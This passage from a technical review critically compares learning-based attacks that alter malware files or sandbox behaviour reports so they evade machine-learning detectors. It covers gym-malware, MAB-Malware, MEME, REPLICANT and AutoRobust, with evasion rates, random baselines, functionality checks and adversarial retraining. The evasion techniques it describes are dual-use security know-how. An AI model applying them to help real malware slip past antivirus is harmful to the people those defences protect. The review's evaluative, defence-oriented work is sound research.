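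The agents may have learned to succeed faster, since their median success took fewer edits than the random policy's in three of the four tests. However, each median covers only the files on which that policy succeeded, and there were fewer than 25 of these for Virut and for ransomware.

The agents may have had too little training. Each had a budget of 50,000 edits, or between 5,000 and 7,200 episodes, and the paper includes no learning curve. What they learned also seems to have transferred poorly to new files. The ransomware agent found 1,543 evasive files during training. If every failed episode used all ten edits, it succeeded in 24% to 31% of its training episodes, but on only 12% of the held-out files. It may have learned tricks that worked on particular files, or the training files may have been easier. A random baseline on the training files would have helped distinguish these explanations.

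Song, Li and colleagues (*MAB-Malware*, 2020) later ran gym-malware on 5,000 files, five times with its learned policy and five times without. Against both detectors they tested, one based on decision trees and the other a neural network, they found the evasion rates "almost identical with or without reinforcement learning". They were promoting a competing method, but their test was far larger than the original, and the results agree.

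McFadden and colleagues include gym-malware among the 66 papers in their review and cite it as a good example of a fully specified reward and of evaluation that follows the standards of its field. It also had the random baseline that the review recommends. Without it, readers couldn't tell how little the agents added. However, each row of the table comes from a single training run, so a one-point gain could easily be luck.

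Anderson and colleagues also uploaded altered files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines. For the general mix, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the agent's edits and to 16 after random edits. Randomly edited files had fewer detections than the agent's files in three of the four collections. The comparison is rough, because the unaltered ransomware files had a median of 52.5 detections in the agent's group and 44.5 in the random group, so the two groups can't have been the same files. Some of the altered files may also have been broken.

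### Retraining the detector

Anderson and colleagues tested whether altered samples could strengthen the detector by adding the 1,543 evasive ransomware files to its 100,000 training files and retraining it. They then ran the same ransomware agent on the 200 held-out files. Its evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%, which they reported as a drop of 33%.

That is a difference of about eight files, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from −2 to 10 points. The attacker also stayed the same while the detector changed, so the experiment measures resistance to an old attack.

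The new detector may also have learned to recognise traces of the editing tool instead of malware. Gym-malware edits files with LIEF, an open-source library, and Anderson and colleagues noticed that LIEF leaves unusual section names in the files it modifies. They warned that a detector retrained on such files may learn to recognise those traces. It could then stop this agent without being any better against an attacker who uses another library, and it might flag harmless files that LIEF had edited. They could have checked for this by passing harmless files through LIEF and adding those to the training data.

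### Changing features and changing programs

LIEF's section names illustrate a general problem that Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They distinguish the problem space of real objects, such as programs, from the feature space of the lists of numbers that a detector computes from those objects. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns a program $z$ into its features, $x = \varphi(z)$.

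An attack in feature space looks for a change $\delta$ such that the detector calls $x + \delta$ harmless. This is fairly easy, because $\delta$ is only a list of numbers. But an attacker needs a program that has those features, and $\varphi$ usually can't be run backwards. Many programs may share one list of features, and other lists may fit no working program. For example, suppose a detector counts how often each byte value occurs in a file. Lowering one count from 500 to 300 means deleting or replacing 200 bytes, some of which may be instructions that the program needs.

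An attack in problem space looks for a sequence of edits $T$ to the program itself. The features of the result are

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for side-effect features, the changes that come along because the edited object has to be a real program. Adding a function call, for instance, may also require adding its parameters and the code it depends on. Side effects can make the detector more suspicious or less, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

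Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a program can exist only if an attack on its features exists. The reverse does not hold. It would hold if the attacker could produce every permitted feature change through some valid edit, which is roughly true of image pixels but not of software. A high success rate in feature space therefore only suggests what might be possible with real programs.

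They also list four things a problem-space attack should define: the edits available to the attacker, the behavior that must stay the same, how the result will look plausible to a human analyst, and which kinds of automatic clean-up it should survive. Gym-malware works in problem space. Its agent edits real files and the detector recomputes the features after each edit, so the evasion rates already include side effects. Gym-malware clearly defined the available edits and assumed that they preserved behavior, but it did not test plausibility or resistance to clean-up.

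### Whether the altered files still worked

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) separates three requirements for an altered file: it must keep a valid format, still run, and still do the same harm. A file can meet the first two requirements but no longer do the same harm.

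Anderson and colleagues chose edits that they expected not to break the files. They then tested ten evasive files from the general mix in a virtual machine, and eight ran properly. Ten files are too few for a useful estimate, since the 95% interval for the share that run properly is 44% to 97%. Anderson and colleagues suspected that malware often departs from the standard Windows file format. Windows can still run such files, but an editing library designed for standard files may damage the program when it writes the file back.

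Song and colleagues tested the edits more thoroughly by applying them one at a time to 50 malware samples and comparing each altered file with its original in a sandbox. Only 93 of the 253 altered files (37%) behaved as before. Adding data at the end of the file was fairly safe, with 45 of 48 files unharmed, but only 48 of the other 205 files (23%) still behaved the same. Three different edits to sections each left exactly 11 of 47 files intact, which suggests that much of the damage came from a step they share, probably LIEF rewriting the file, and not from the edits themselves. When Song and colleagues rewrote the edits with a different library and added safety checks, 217 of 225 files kept their behavior.

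Kozák and colleagues tested the same environment on 100 harmless programs, because malware may detect a sandbox and behave differently. They ran each program three times before and three times after a single edit, then compared its processes, its calls to Windows functions and the sandbox's summary of its behavior. Depending on the edit, from 4 to 100 programs still worked. The low of 4 came from adding a section, while packing left 73 working.

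The two studies got very different results for some edits. Renaming a section left behavior unchanged in 89% of the harmless programs tested by Kozák and colleagues, but in only 23% of the malware samples tested by Song and colleagues. The gap fits the suspicion that malware files tend to be more irregular and so easier to damage, but some of it may come from the studies' different criteria for unchanged behavior. The lower figure is probably more relevant to attacks that modify malware.

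Neither study gives a correction for the original evasion rates. Both tested single edits, usually on files that had not evaded anything, and the successes in the original study relied heavily on packing, which Song and colleagues did not test. As a rough guide, if 73% of the evasive files from the general mix still worked, the agent's 24% evasion rate would fall to 18%, and if only 37% worked, it would fall to 9%. The random policy's rate would fall too, and even a small difference in how often the two policies broke files could erase the agent's one-point lead.

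### Reuse and later corrections

Gym-malware became a common starting point for later research. It uses OpenAI Gym, a standard interface between agents and environments, so other researchers could replace the agent, the detector or the edits without rebuilding the rest. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) calls it "pioneering" and notes that many later generators share its edits.

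Some successors addressed the broken files. According to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), a system called DQEAF kept only some of the edits, to avoid corrupting files, and achieved a higher evasion rate. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Samples against Ensemble Learning-based Windows PE Malware* (2023) kept ten edits and added a sandbox stage to check that altered files still ran and were still malicious. It also changed the reward for an evasion at step $t$, with a limit of $t_{\max}$ steps, to

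$$r_t = 100 \times 20^{-(t-1)/t_{\max}}.$$

With a limit of ten edits, the agent earns a reward of 100 for evading the classifier at the first edit and 6.7 for evading it at the tenth. This gives the agent a much stronger incentive to finish early than the original flat reward of 10 did.

When a successor to gym-malware changes both the edits and the agent, a higher evasion rate doesn't show which change helped. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Android malware research in *REPLICANT*, noting that papers often introduce new edits together with a new strategy for choosing among them. In their own comparison, they gave every attack the same edits and the same access to the detector. Their agent evaded seven Android detectors 78.8% of the time on average, 21% to 39% better in relative terms than earlier attacks. Because every attack had the same edits, that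 lead is good evidence that the agent learned a strategy for choosing among them.

Kozák and colleagues rebuilt most of gym-malware. They changed the editing library, tested each edit in the sandbox, described the file to the agent with features that the target detectors did not use, and allowed up to 50 edits. Their best agent evaded a tree-based detector on 53.8% of 2,000 test malware files, compared with 36.9% for random choice among the same edits. The gain was 17 points, with an interval from about 14 to 20, so a learned policy can clearly beat random edits in this kind of environment. But the interval covers only the choice of test files, and the result comes from one selected agent. That agent had evaded the detector on 90.4% of the validation files used to select it, and Kozák and colleagues suspected overfitting.

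The trained agent's advantage also disappeared against other targets. Across eight leading antivirus products, its files evaded detection 2.3% of the time on average, compared with 11.7% for the randomly edited files.

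## MAB-Malware and MEME: is a sequence of decisions needed, and at what cost in queries?

Kozák and colleagues' best agent beat random edits by 17 points, but it may have learned only that some edits work more often than others, without learning any sequence. Song and colleagues designed MAB-Malware on the assumption that this knowledge is enough. They treat the choice of edits as a bandit problem, in which the method's choices don't change the situation it faces next.

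Their main argument is that a detector may flag a file because of one feature, such as a known sequence of bytes, and will keep flagging it until an edit changes that feature, however many other edits the attacker makes. So the only state worth modelling is "still detected". In an earlier preprint, Song and colleagues added that most edits are independent and produce the same file in any order. With eight kinds of edit and ten steps, there are over a billion possible sequences ($8^{10}$), but only 256 combinations if order and repetition make no difference.

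This argument is stronger for detectors that match signatures than for classifiers that add up evidence from many features. Against a classifier, an edit may bring a file closer to the threshold without crossing it, and the best next edit may depend on what has already changed. Even when the order of edits doesn't matter, it helps to know which ones have been made, since resetting the same field twice achieves nothing.

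### The update rule

MAB-Malware chooses among options that each pair a type of edit with content, such as material copied from a harmless program. It starts with eight options that pick any content they need at random. When one of them helps a file evade the detector, the method saves that edit and its content as a new option, which it can try on other files.

For each option $i$, the method keeps a count of successes, $\alpha_i$, and a count of failures, $\beta_i$, both starting at 1. Together they define a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the option's unknown success rate $\theta_i$ is:

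$$p(\theta_i) \propto \theta_i^{\alpha_i-1}(1-\theta_i)^{\beta_i-1}$$

At each step, the method uses Thompson sampling, which draws one value from each option's distribution and applies the option with the highest draw. If the detector still flags the file, $\beta_i$ rises by 1. If the file gets through, $\alpha_i$ rises by 1 for each edit found to be necessary.

For example, if an option has 20 successes and 60 failures, the success rates drawn for it average about 0.26. A new option has a flat distribution, so its draw will beat the tested option's draw 74% of the time. After five failures, that falls to 18%, so the method tries new options often at first and soon picks the bad ones less often. Song and colleagues preferred this to a deterministic rule partly because antivirus products can take minutes to scan a file, and a deterministic rule would keep choosing the same option until the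 results came back.

### Crediting the edits that mattered

A file that evades the detector may carry many edits that had nothing to do with its success, and rewarding all of them would reinforce edits that didn't help. After each success, MAB-Malware therefore removes one edit at a time and tests the file again. If the file still evades the detector, the method leaves that edit out. If not, it tries to replace the edit with a smaller one that changes fewer features, for example by adding one byte instead of a large block.

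In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the method applied five edits and found the first four unnecessary, so it credited only the fifth. Testing the removals took five queries, and testing smaller versions of the fifth edit took up to three more.

The files that the bandit got past the detector usually needed only one or two edits. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that edits depend on each other only weakly. But any files that need a careful sequence of edits would mostly be among the bandit's failures, which this finding excludes.

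The counting also understates the success of edits that work only in combination. If a file evades the detector only after two edits, the first edit counts as a failure when the detector still flags the file, then as a success once the second edit works. Its recorded success rate therefore cannot rise much above 50%, even if the pair works every time.

### Evasion rates

Song and colleagues compared MAB-Malware with gym-malware and with GAMMA, a genetic algorithm that adds material from harmless programs. They tested all three on 5,000 files against two research classifiers: a tree-based model from the EMBER project and MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. They tested only MAB-Malware and GAMMA against three unnamed antivirus products, using 1,000 files, because gym-malware was too slow.

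| Target | MAB-Malware | GAMMA | Gym-malware's agent | Random choice among gym-malware's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 74.4% | 50.0% | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| MalConv | 97.7% | 63.6% | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| Antivirus 1 | 32.0% | 5.6% | – | – |
| Antivirus 2 | 46.2% | 11.4% | – | – |
| Antivirus 3 | 48.3% | 12.8% | – | – |

These figures don't show how much the bandit contributed, because each system had its own edits. Song and colleagues therefore also tried choosing among MAB-Malware's edits at random and with Monte Carlo tree search, which plans ahead by exploring branching sequences. Against the research classifiers, the bandit did much better than random choice, while tree search was hardly better than random. However, only the bandit could reuse successful content and credit individual edits, so the comparison supports the whole design but can't show how much of the gain came from dropping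 the state.

Choosing edits at random would have achieved most of the bandit's lead over GAMMA on the antivirus products. In the preprint, Song and colleagues compared the bandit with random choice among the same edits. The bandit raised the evasion rate by 8% to 9%, presumably percentage points, on Antivirus 2 and 3. On Antivirus 1, it was faster at first but ended with almost the same rate. The published paper replaces this baseline with GAMMA, which makes the bandit look much stronger. The bandit leads GAMMA by about 35 points on Antivirus 2 and 3, but random choice would have led by about 27. On Antivirus 1, random choice would have had nearly the same lead as the bandit.

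Changing a single byte was enough to get 33 files past Antivirus 1, about a tenth of the files that evaded it. The antivirus products may partly rely on matching exact fingerprints of known files, which any edit would change.

### What a stateless rival can show

A bandit chooses using only how often each option has worked, so it can't adapt to the file or to earlier edits. If it scores as well as a stateful agent with the same edits, information and budget, the agent's score isn't evidence that the agent learned a sequence of edits, though it may have.

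Beating a badly trained agent shows much less. Gym-malware's agent did no better than random choice, so it had probably learned no useful sequence. *MERLIN* (2022) describes stateful agents that did far better against EMBER. One used deep Q-learning and reached 67%. Another used REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy according to the return of whole episodes, and reached 74.2%. That is close to the bandit's 74.4%, but the two systems were not tested under the same conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the need for a sequence of decisions.

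A stateful agent can also outperform a stateless one for reasons other than planning. Its state describes the file, and different files may need different edits. A contextual bandit would help separate this effect from planning, because it sees the file but ignores how each edit affects later edits. If it matched the stateful agent, the advantage would come from adapting to files rather than planning a sequence.

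### When edits interact

Song and colleagues acknowledge that order matters for some edits, such as adding several sections to a file. Edits interact more often in the Android attacks that McFadden and colleagues studied, where each edit inserts a fragment of code from a harmless app. Two fragments can contain conflicting code, and an attacker may add only a limited amount, so an early choice can rule out a better one later. A fragment may also add nothing if its features are already present.

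McFadden and colleagues adapted MAB-Malware's bandit to these edits and compared it with their own REPLICANT agent, which sees the app's current features. In their easiest setting, each attack was trained on a detector of the same design as the target. REPLICANT led the bandit by only 1 and 4 points against two linear detectors. A linear detector computes a weighted sum of features, so a new feature changes the score by the same amount whatever else the app contains. A simple ranking of edits should therefore be nearly enough.

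The agent led by 17 points against a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and by about 24 against two neural networks. In these detectors, the effect of one feature can depend on others. The large leads are consistent with the agent gaining its advantage from these interactions, but it led by only 2 and 4 points against two other neural networks.

Factors other than planning could also explain the larger leads. The agent adapts to each app, which a contextual bandit can do without planning, but McFadden and colleagues did not include one. The agent also chooses when to query the detector. With 20 queries and up to 100 steps, it can try several edits between queries, whereas MAB-Malware in its original form queries the detector after every edit.

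### MEME: practising on a copy of the detector

MAB-Malware learns while it attacks, and its queries add up. With about 60 attempts per file and 5,000 files, it could make up to 300,000 attempts, not counting the tests for unnecessary edits. Rigaki and Garcia (2023), in *The Power of MEME*, criticised earlier work for never limiting the total number of queries. Their method, MEME, trains an agent with 2,048 queries by building a copy of the detector:

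1. The agent trains by proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for 1,024 steps against the real detector. The method stores each file's features and the detector's label.
2. A tree-based model learns to imitate the detector from these labels and from a large set of other labelled files.
3. The agent trains for 2,048 steps against the copy, which costs no queries.
4. The agent makes another 1,024 edits against the real detector, and the results go into the training data for a better copy. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat once.

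The four targets were EMBER, two classifiers trained on the Sorel-20M dataset, and Microsoft Defender, the antivirus built into Windows. Rigaki and Garcia split 1,000 malware files into 700 for training and 300 for testing, in five different ways. They compared MEME with random choice, an ordinary PPO agent, MAB-Malware and GAMMA. Each method had four hours. GAMMA was limited to 15 iterations, and the others to 15 edits or attempts per file. MAB-Malware and GAMMA had no limit on total queries, because their software did not support one.

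MEME evaded the four targets on 32% to 73% of files, beating the ordinary PPO agent on each by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is the fairest comparison in the study, since both agents had the same edits, settings and number of training queries. The gain probably comes from MEME's 4,096 extra training steps against the copy, which need computing time but no extra queries.

Even so, MEME's agent may not plan far ahead. Rigaki and Garcia used automatic tuning to select a discount factor of 0.854, so when the agent picks its first edit, a reward for the fifteenth edit counts for only 11% of its full value.

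MEME also beat GAMMA on all four targets and MAB-Malware on three, but these results are harder to interpret. The systems used different versions of the edits, which Rigaki and Garcia suggest may be why random choice outscored GAMMA and MAB-Malware on two targets. GAMMA was also so slow that it usually processed fewer than 100 files. If its evasion rate counted the files it never reached as failures, the rate could be at most about a third.

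The copy gave the same label as the real detector on 97% to 99% of ordinary test files, but this is weak evidence that they would agree on altered malware. Two detectors that are each right on 98% of files must agree on at least 96% of them, even if they never make a mistake on the same file. Rigaki and Garcia also compared which features mattered most to each model. For the hardest target, a neural network, the copy shared only four of the original's top ten features, although their labels agreed 98.4% of the time.

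### How the budget changes the ranking

On Microsoft Defender, MEME reached 59% and random choice 40%. The learned policy clearly helped on each file, but it first needed 2,048 queries for training. The average number of queries per evasive file is

$$\frac{T + nq}{ne},$$

where $T$ is the number of training queries, $n$ the number of files attacked, $q$ the average number of queries per file and $e$ the evasion rate. Rigaki and Garcia report an average of 9.48 edits per file for MEME and 11.84 for random choice. If each edit takes one query and the rates stay the same for any number of files, the costs are:

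| Files attacked | MEME | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 queries per success | 30 |
| 300 | 28 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 17 | 30 |

MEME needs fewer queries in total than random choice only when attacking more than about 257 files, because it first uses 2,048 queries for training. With those queries, random choice could attack 173 files and get about 69 of them past the detector.

Stricter limits on queries per file can also change which method ranks higher. McFadden and colleagues tested two ways of using the same trained agent. In the first, the agent altered apps until they evaded a practice detector, then submitted them to the real target, and it succeeded 43.3% of the time. In the second, it attacked the target directly, kept editing after each failure, and succeeded 78.8% of the time within 20 queries. The second method overtook the first within three queries on average, so someone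 who could submit each app only once would probably do better with the first.

MAB-Malware also depends on a large budget because it learns from the files it attacks. Rigaki and Garcia's test allowed 15 attempts on each of 300 files, so MAB-Malware had at most 4,500 attempts to learn from, compared with up to 300,000 in its original test. This may partly explain its lower rank in their test. Its original evasion rate describes performance over a long series of attacks on one detector, and the first few files in such a series would be harder to get past the detector.

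### Comparisons under equal conditions

McFadden and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison so far. They adapted five earlier agents from Windows to Android and gave them the same edits, the same practice detectors and 20 queries per app. They tested 1,764 pairings of practice and target detectors, with ten runs of each. Because every attack already had a practice detector, MEME's copying stage was unnecessary, and they tested only its PPO agent.

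| Method | Evasion rate, all pairings | Evasion rate, same design and features | Queries per app, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT agent | 78.8% | 96.6% | 7.4 |
| MEME's agent | 73.2% | 89.8% | 8.5 |
| MAB-Malware's bandit | 71.2% | 85.6% | 9.0 |
| Random choice | 59.4% | 62.6% | 10.4 |
| Three deep Q-learning agents | 56.6–59.7% | 58.4–63.9% | 11.0–12.6 |

Over all pairings, random choice achieved three-quarters of the REPLICANT agent's evasion rate. The bandit's rate was 12 points higher than that of random choice, and the REPLICANT agent's was another 8 points higher. So the bandit, which has no state, achieved about three-fifths of the total gain from learning. MEME's agent, which does use a state, led the bandit by only 2 points. The deep Q-learning agents did about as well as random choice or slightly worse, which suggests that a state helps little if the agent fails to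 learn from it.

However, the agents did not all get the same amount of training. The REPLICANT agent trained for 25,000 episodes of at least two steps each, which is at least eight times the 6,144 steps that MEME's agent had. The deep Q-learning agents had 1,000 episodes each. McFadden and colleagues mostly kept the settings from the original papers, which is a reasonable way to reproduce those methods, but some of the REPLICANT agent's lead may come from longer training rather than better design.

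Their comparison with older Android attacks gave every attack the same edits, with one exception. AdvDroidZero got a reduced set of 662 because it did worse with the full set of several thousand. In a smaller test with only those 662 edits, the REPLICANT agent still led by 76.6% to 51.8%. REPLICANT's rate rose to 95.5% with the full set, so the choice of edits changed it by about 19 points.

The results also depended on which apps counted as malware. The main dataset includes any app flagged by at least two antivirus engines. When McFadden and colleagues raised this threshold to four, random choice rose from 59.4% to 81.8% and the REPLICANT agent from 78.8% to 94.1%. They suggest that clearer labels produced better practice detectors. The agent's lead over random choice shrank from 19 points to 12.

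Other recent comparisons are less controlled. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that malware produced by MAB-Malware and one other generator evaded its target detectors 90% to 93% of the time. But each generator's samples were tested against the detector they were made for. The rates also exclude files that a generator left unaltered, so they can't be compared directly with rates for all initially detected files.

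*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (May 2026) compares generators by how much they lower EMBER's score and how much they enlarge the file. Generators trained against EMBER lowered its score effectively, but those trained against other targets did better on some of the weaker antivirus products. GAMMA was effective but tended to produce larger files. MalwareTotal had the best average ratio of score reduction to added size.

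## AutoRobust: editing behaviour reports, and a strong random baseline

The agents in the last two sections edit programs. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, built AutoRobust, whose agent edits the report that a sandbox produces after running a program. Their purpose was defensive. After each round of attacks, they added the altered reports to the detector's training data, labelled as malware, and trained the detector again. This is adversarial training, which aims to solve

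$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in C(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(h_\phi(x'), y\big)\right].$$

Here $h_\phi$ is the detector with parameters $\phi$, $x$ is a report with true label $y$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which grows as the detector's answer gets worse. $C(x)$ is the set of reports an attacker could produce instead of $x$. The agent performs the inner maximisation by searching for altered reports that fool the detector, and retraining performs the outer minimisation. For images, $C(x)$ usually contains all pictures within a small distance of the original. Altered malware does not have to resemble the original, so Tsingenopoulos and colleagues instead define $C(x)$ by the changes a real program could make to its own behaviour.

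### The detector and the permitted edits

The target was a neural network that reads structured text of any length. An industrial partner supplied the model, which is one component of a well-known commercial antivirus. Evading this model is not the same as evading the product, because Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained it on their own collection of 26,200 Windows programs, and an antivirus product also has other modules.

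The collection contained 8,600 harmless programs and 17,600 malware samples from three families, chosen because they act maliciously even without a network connection. Each program ran for 150 seconds in an offline sandbox. The detector's input was a summary of the program's activity in 13 categories, such as files, registry keys (Windows settings), commands and Windows functions. The detector had only three malware families to recognise, so high accuracy on unaltered reports is not very surprising.

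In AutoRobust's threat model, the attacker knows the training data, the detector's parameters and the output of a tool that explains the detector's decisions. The attacker can change the compiled program but not its source code or the training data. The altered program must still do what the original did.

Under these assumptions, the agent may add entries in any category, because a program can always do something extra. It may replace entries in every category except Windows functions, where a replacement could break the program. It may not remove entries, because that would require rewriting the source code. If the agent renames a file, the environment also changes the name wherever else it appears, so that the program does not seem to run a file it never created.

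The rule for replacements is probably too permissive. Malware can usually rename files it creates, but a program that reads a particular Windows setting from the registry has to use that setting's real name. The published rules allow replacing registry entries in general, so some edited reports may describe programs that would no longer work.

The main experiments edited the reports directly and changed no executables. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that running a new program after every edit would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. They also built a proof of concept that made the edits while malware was running, by modifying the sandbox's monitoring component, and checked a handful of cases by hand. This is some evidence that malware can keep working under such changes, but it does not show that an attacker could build them into the malware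 itself, where the extra code might leave traces in the report. Checking only the final results would have been much faster than checking every edit, since running 500 altered programs for 150 seconds each takes about 21 hours, though someone would first have to build them.

At each step, the agent chooses an operation, a category and a source of replacement text. The three operations are adding an entry typical of harmless programs, replacing an existing entry, and replacing the entries that the explanation tool ranks as most important to the detector's decision. The state is 32 numbers from the detector's last hidden layer. The agent earns rewards when the score for the correct class falls and the score for the target class rises, and some versions also penalise long episodes or forbidden edits.

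### Results on the antivirus model

For 15 rounds, AutoRobust alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it. Each round trained a new agent from scratch, because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector. The final test also used a new agent, with reports that were not used to train either the agent or the detector. This is a harder test than the one in the gym-malware study, where Anderson and colleagues retrained the detector but attacked it with the same agent as before.

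Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested one detector that separates malware from harmless programs and another that also identifies the malware family. For comparison, they hardened each detector with gradient-based adversarial training, which constructs the altered examples by calculating how small changes in the input affect the detector's output.

| Detector | Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits | Attack success, up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
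|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Malware or harmless | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Malware or harmless | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Malware family | Ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline result is a fall in attack success from about 100% to about 0%, but the 100% comes from the family detector, where an attack succeeds if the score for the correct class falls to 0.5 or below. A sample that the detector assigns to the wrong malware family therefore counts as a success, even though the detector still recognises it as malware. The figures of 74% and 80% better indicate how often malware passed as harmless.

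The edit budgets were large relative to the reports, which average about 1,000 entries. With 1,000 edits, an agent could double an average report's length or replace much of its content. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that as few as ten edits were often enough to evade the original detectors, so most of the budget was probably unnecessary for those samples.

Retraining defeated this kind of attack without reducing accuracy. According to the explanation tool, it also changed what the detectors relied on. The detector that separates malware from harmless programs had relied mainly on files, but after retraining it relied less on them and more on registry keys and commands. In the retrained family detector, Windows functions became the most important category. They are the only entries that the agent can't replace, which suggests that the detector had shifted towards features that are harder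 to disguise.

The table has no random baseline, so it cannot show how much the learned policy contributed. One of the three operations uses the explanation tool to find the most important entries, so even an untrained policy that chose operations at random would attack those entries about a third of the time.

### What the robustness guarantee covers

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove a theorem about robustness. Suppose the attacker gets a reward of 1 for evading the detector within the step limit and 0 otherwise, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$. The detector is robust with probability $p$ if and only if the best possible policy, $\pi^*$, has

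$$J(\pi^*) = 1 - p.$$

The proof is short because the average of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is the share of successes. If the best possible attacker evades detection on 10% of reports, the detector withstands the attack on the other 90%.

An experiment, however, measures a trained policy $\hat{\pi}$, which may be worse than the best one. Since $J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*)$, it follows that

$$p \le 1 - J(\hat{\pi}).$$

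The measured robustness is an upper limit on the true robustness. If the trained agent evades on 2% of reports and the best possible agent would evade on 30%, the measured robustness is 98% when the true value is 70%. The theorem gives a guarantee only if the agent has found the best policy, and an agent can stop improving without having found it.

The results suggest that these agents were not optimal. Against the ordinary family detector, they succeeded 100% of the time when allowed 1,000 edits and 99.8% of the time when allowed 2,000. An optimal attacker can't do worse on the same reports when allowed more edits, because it could stop after 1,000. The difference is tiny, but it points to imperfect learning or to chance in the environment.

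The results for the hardened detectors are open to more serious doubt. With 1,000 edits allowed, the detectors' average score for altered malware was still 1.00. The agent learns from drops in that score, so it had almost nothing to learn from. It may have failed because no permitted sequence of edits would work, or because the score gave it no guidance on which edits to try. Attacking the hardened detectors with other methods, such as a long random search, would help distinguish these explanations.

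Even with an optimal agent, the theorem would cover only one detector, one set of edits and one step limit. A malware author who rewrites the source code can make changes that the agent can't, such as removing behaviour altogether. The value of $p$ is also an average over a population of malware, so it does not certify any particular file, and it could be much lower for families outside the experiment. A finite test also leaves some uncertainty, since zero successes in 500 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%.

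Attackers can also combine agents. If two agents each evade detection on 10% of reports, with no overlap, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 20%. A robustness test should therefore count a report as safe only if every available attack fails on it.

### The re-run on public data

McFadden and colleagues rebuilt AutoRobust to find out how much of its effect comes from learning. They used a public dataset of behaviour reports and replaced the antivirus model with a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model that converts text into lists of numbers. They attacked this detector but did not repeat the adversarial training, so their results concern the agent, not the defence. As in most of the original work, they edited reports and produced no executables.

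| | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| State | 32 numbers | 768 numbers |
| Operations | Add, replace, replace the most important entries | Add, replace |
| Categories | 13 | 13 |
| Sources of replacement text | 4 | 4 |
| Step limit per episode | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Training steps per agent | 20,000 to 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Main measure | Attack success rate | Mean malware score |

The re-run has two versions of the reward. In the first, the reward at step $t$ is the fall in malware probability,

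$$r_t = p_{t-1} - p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is now the detector's malware probability after step $t$. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total fall over the episode. An agent that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.51 earns 0.44 but fails to evade the detector. If it reaches 0.49 it earns 0.46 and succeeds, so the reward hardly distinguishes a near miss from a success.

The second version adds a bonus of $100/t$ for evasion at step $t$, which is 10 at step 10, 1 at step 100 and 0.2 at step 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus at step 100 is worth about 0.37 at the start of an episode, and one at step 500 about 0.001. The bonus therefore strongly favours early evasion and gives the agent almost no incentive to prepare for a late success. McFadden and colleagues do not say which reward produced their reported results.

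The experiments compared three policies. Agents with full access could see the 768 numbers that the detector's language model computes from the report. Agents with restricted access worked without these numbers, which is more realistic for an outside attacker. The third policy chose at random from the same actions. Each comparison used 20 runs of 20 evaluation episodes, or 400 episodes per policy.

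The results appear only as a plot of mean malware scores with 95% and 99% confidence intervals, without printed values. McFadden and colleagues conclude that trained agents can do better than random choice, but that random choice already performs well and the available actions account for a large part of the performance. They add that full access does not guarantee a better result, because an agent may struggle to learn even with the information.

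### How much random choice explains

The mean score alone doesn't show how often malware evaded the detector. In the original study, a mean score of 0.23 went with a success rate of 80.2% on one detector, while a mean of 0.25 went with 99.8% on the other. Evasion requires a score below 0.5, and the scale in the re-run's plot runs from 0.5 to 1. The average episode therefore seems to have ended without evasion under all three policies, although many individual episodes may have succeeded. Random choice was strong in that it lowered the score a lot compared with the trained agents, but it did not necessarily get most of the malware past the detector.

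To calculate the share of the effect that random choice achieves, one also needs the mean score before any edits, $s_0$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{s_0 - s_{\text{random}}}{s_0 - s_{\text{agent}}}$$

Suppose random choice lowered the score to 0.75 and an agent lowered it to 0.65. Random choice would have achieved two-thirds of the agent's reduction if the reports started at 0.95, but only one-third if they started at 0.80. McFadden and colleagues do not give the starting score, but a good classifier usually gives detected malware a score near 1, so their conclusion is plausible.

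Random choice is likely to do well here because half of the operations add entries from harmless programs. The designers have therefore already built knowledge of harmless behaviour into the action set, and a random policy benefits from it without having to learn it. An extra baseline that added meaningless entries instead would show how much of the effect comes from the borrowed content and how much from making the report longer.

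The 1,000-step limit also helps the random policy. The three-part action has $2 \times 13 \times 4 = 104$ combinations, and a random policy tries each about ten times in 1,000 steps. Each category receives about 38 additions and 38 attempted replacements. If one kind of edit works well against the detector, a random policy will use it repeatedly in every long episode. The environment also stops the episode as soon as the score falls below 0.5, so a random policy can't undo a success with further edits.

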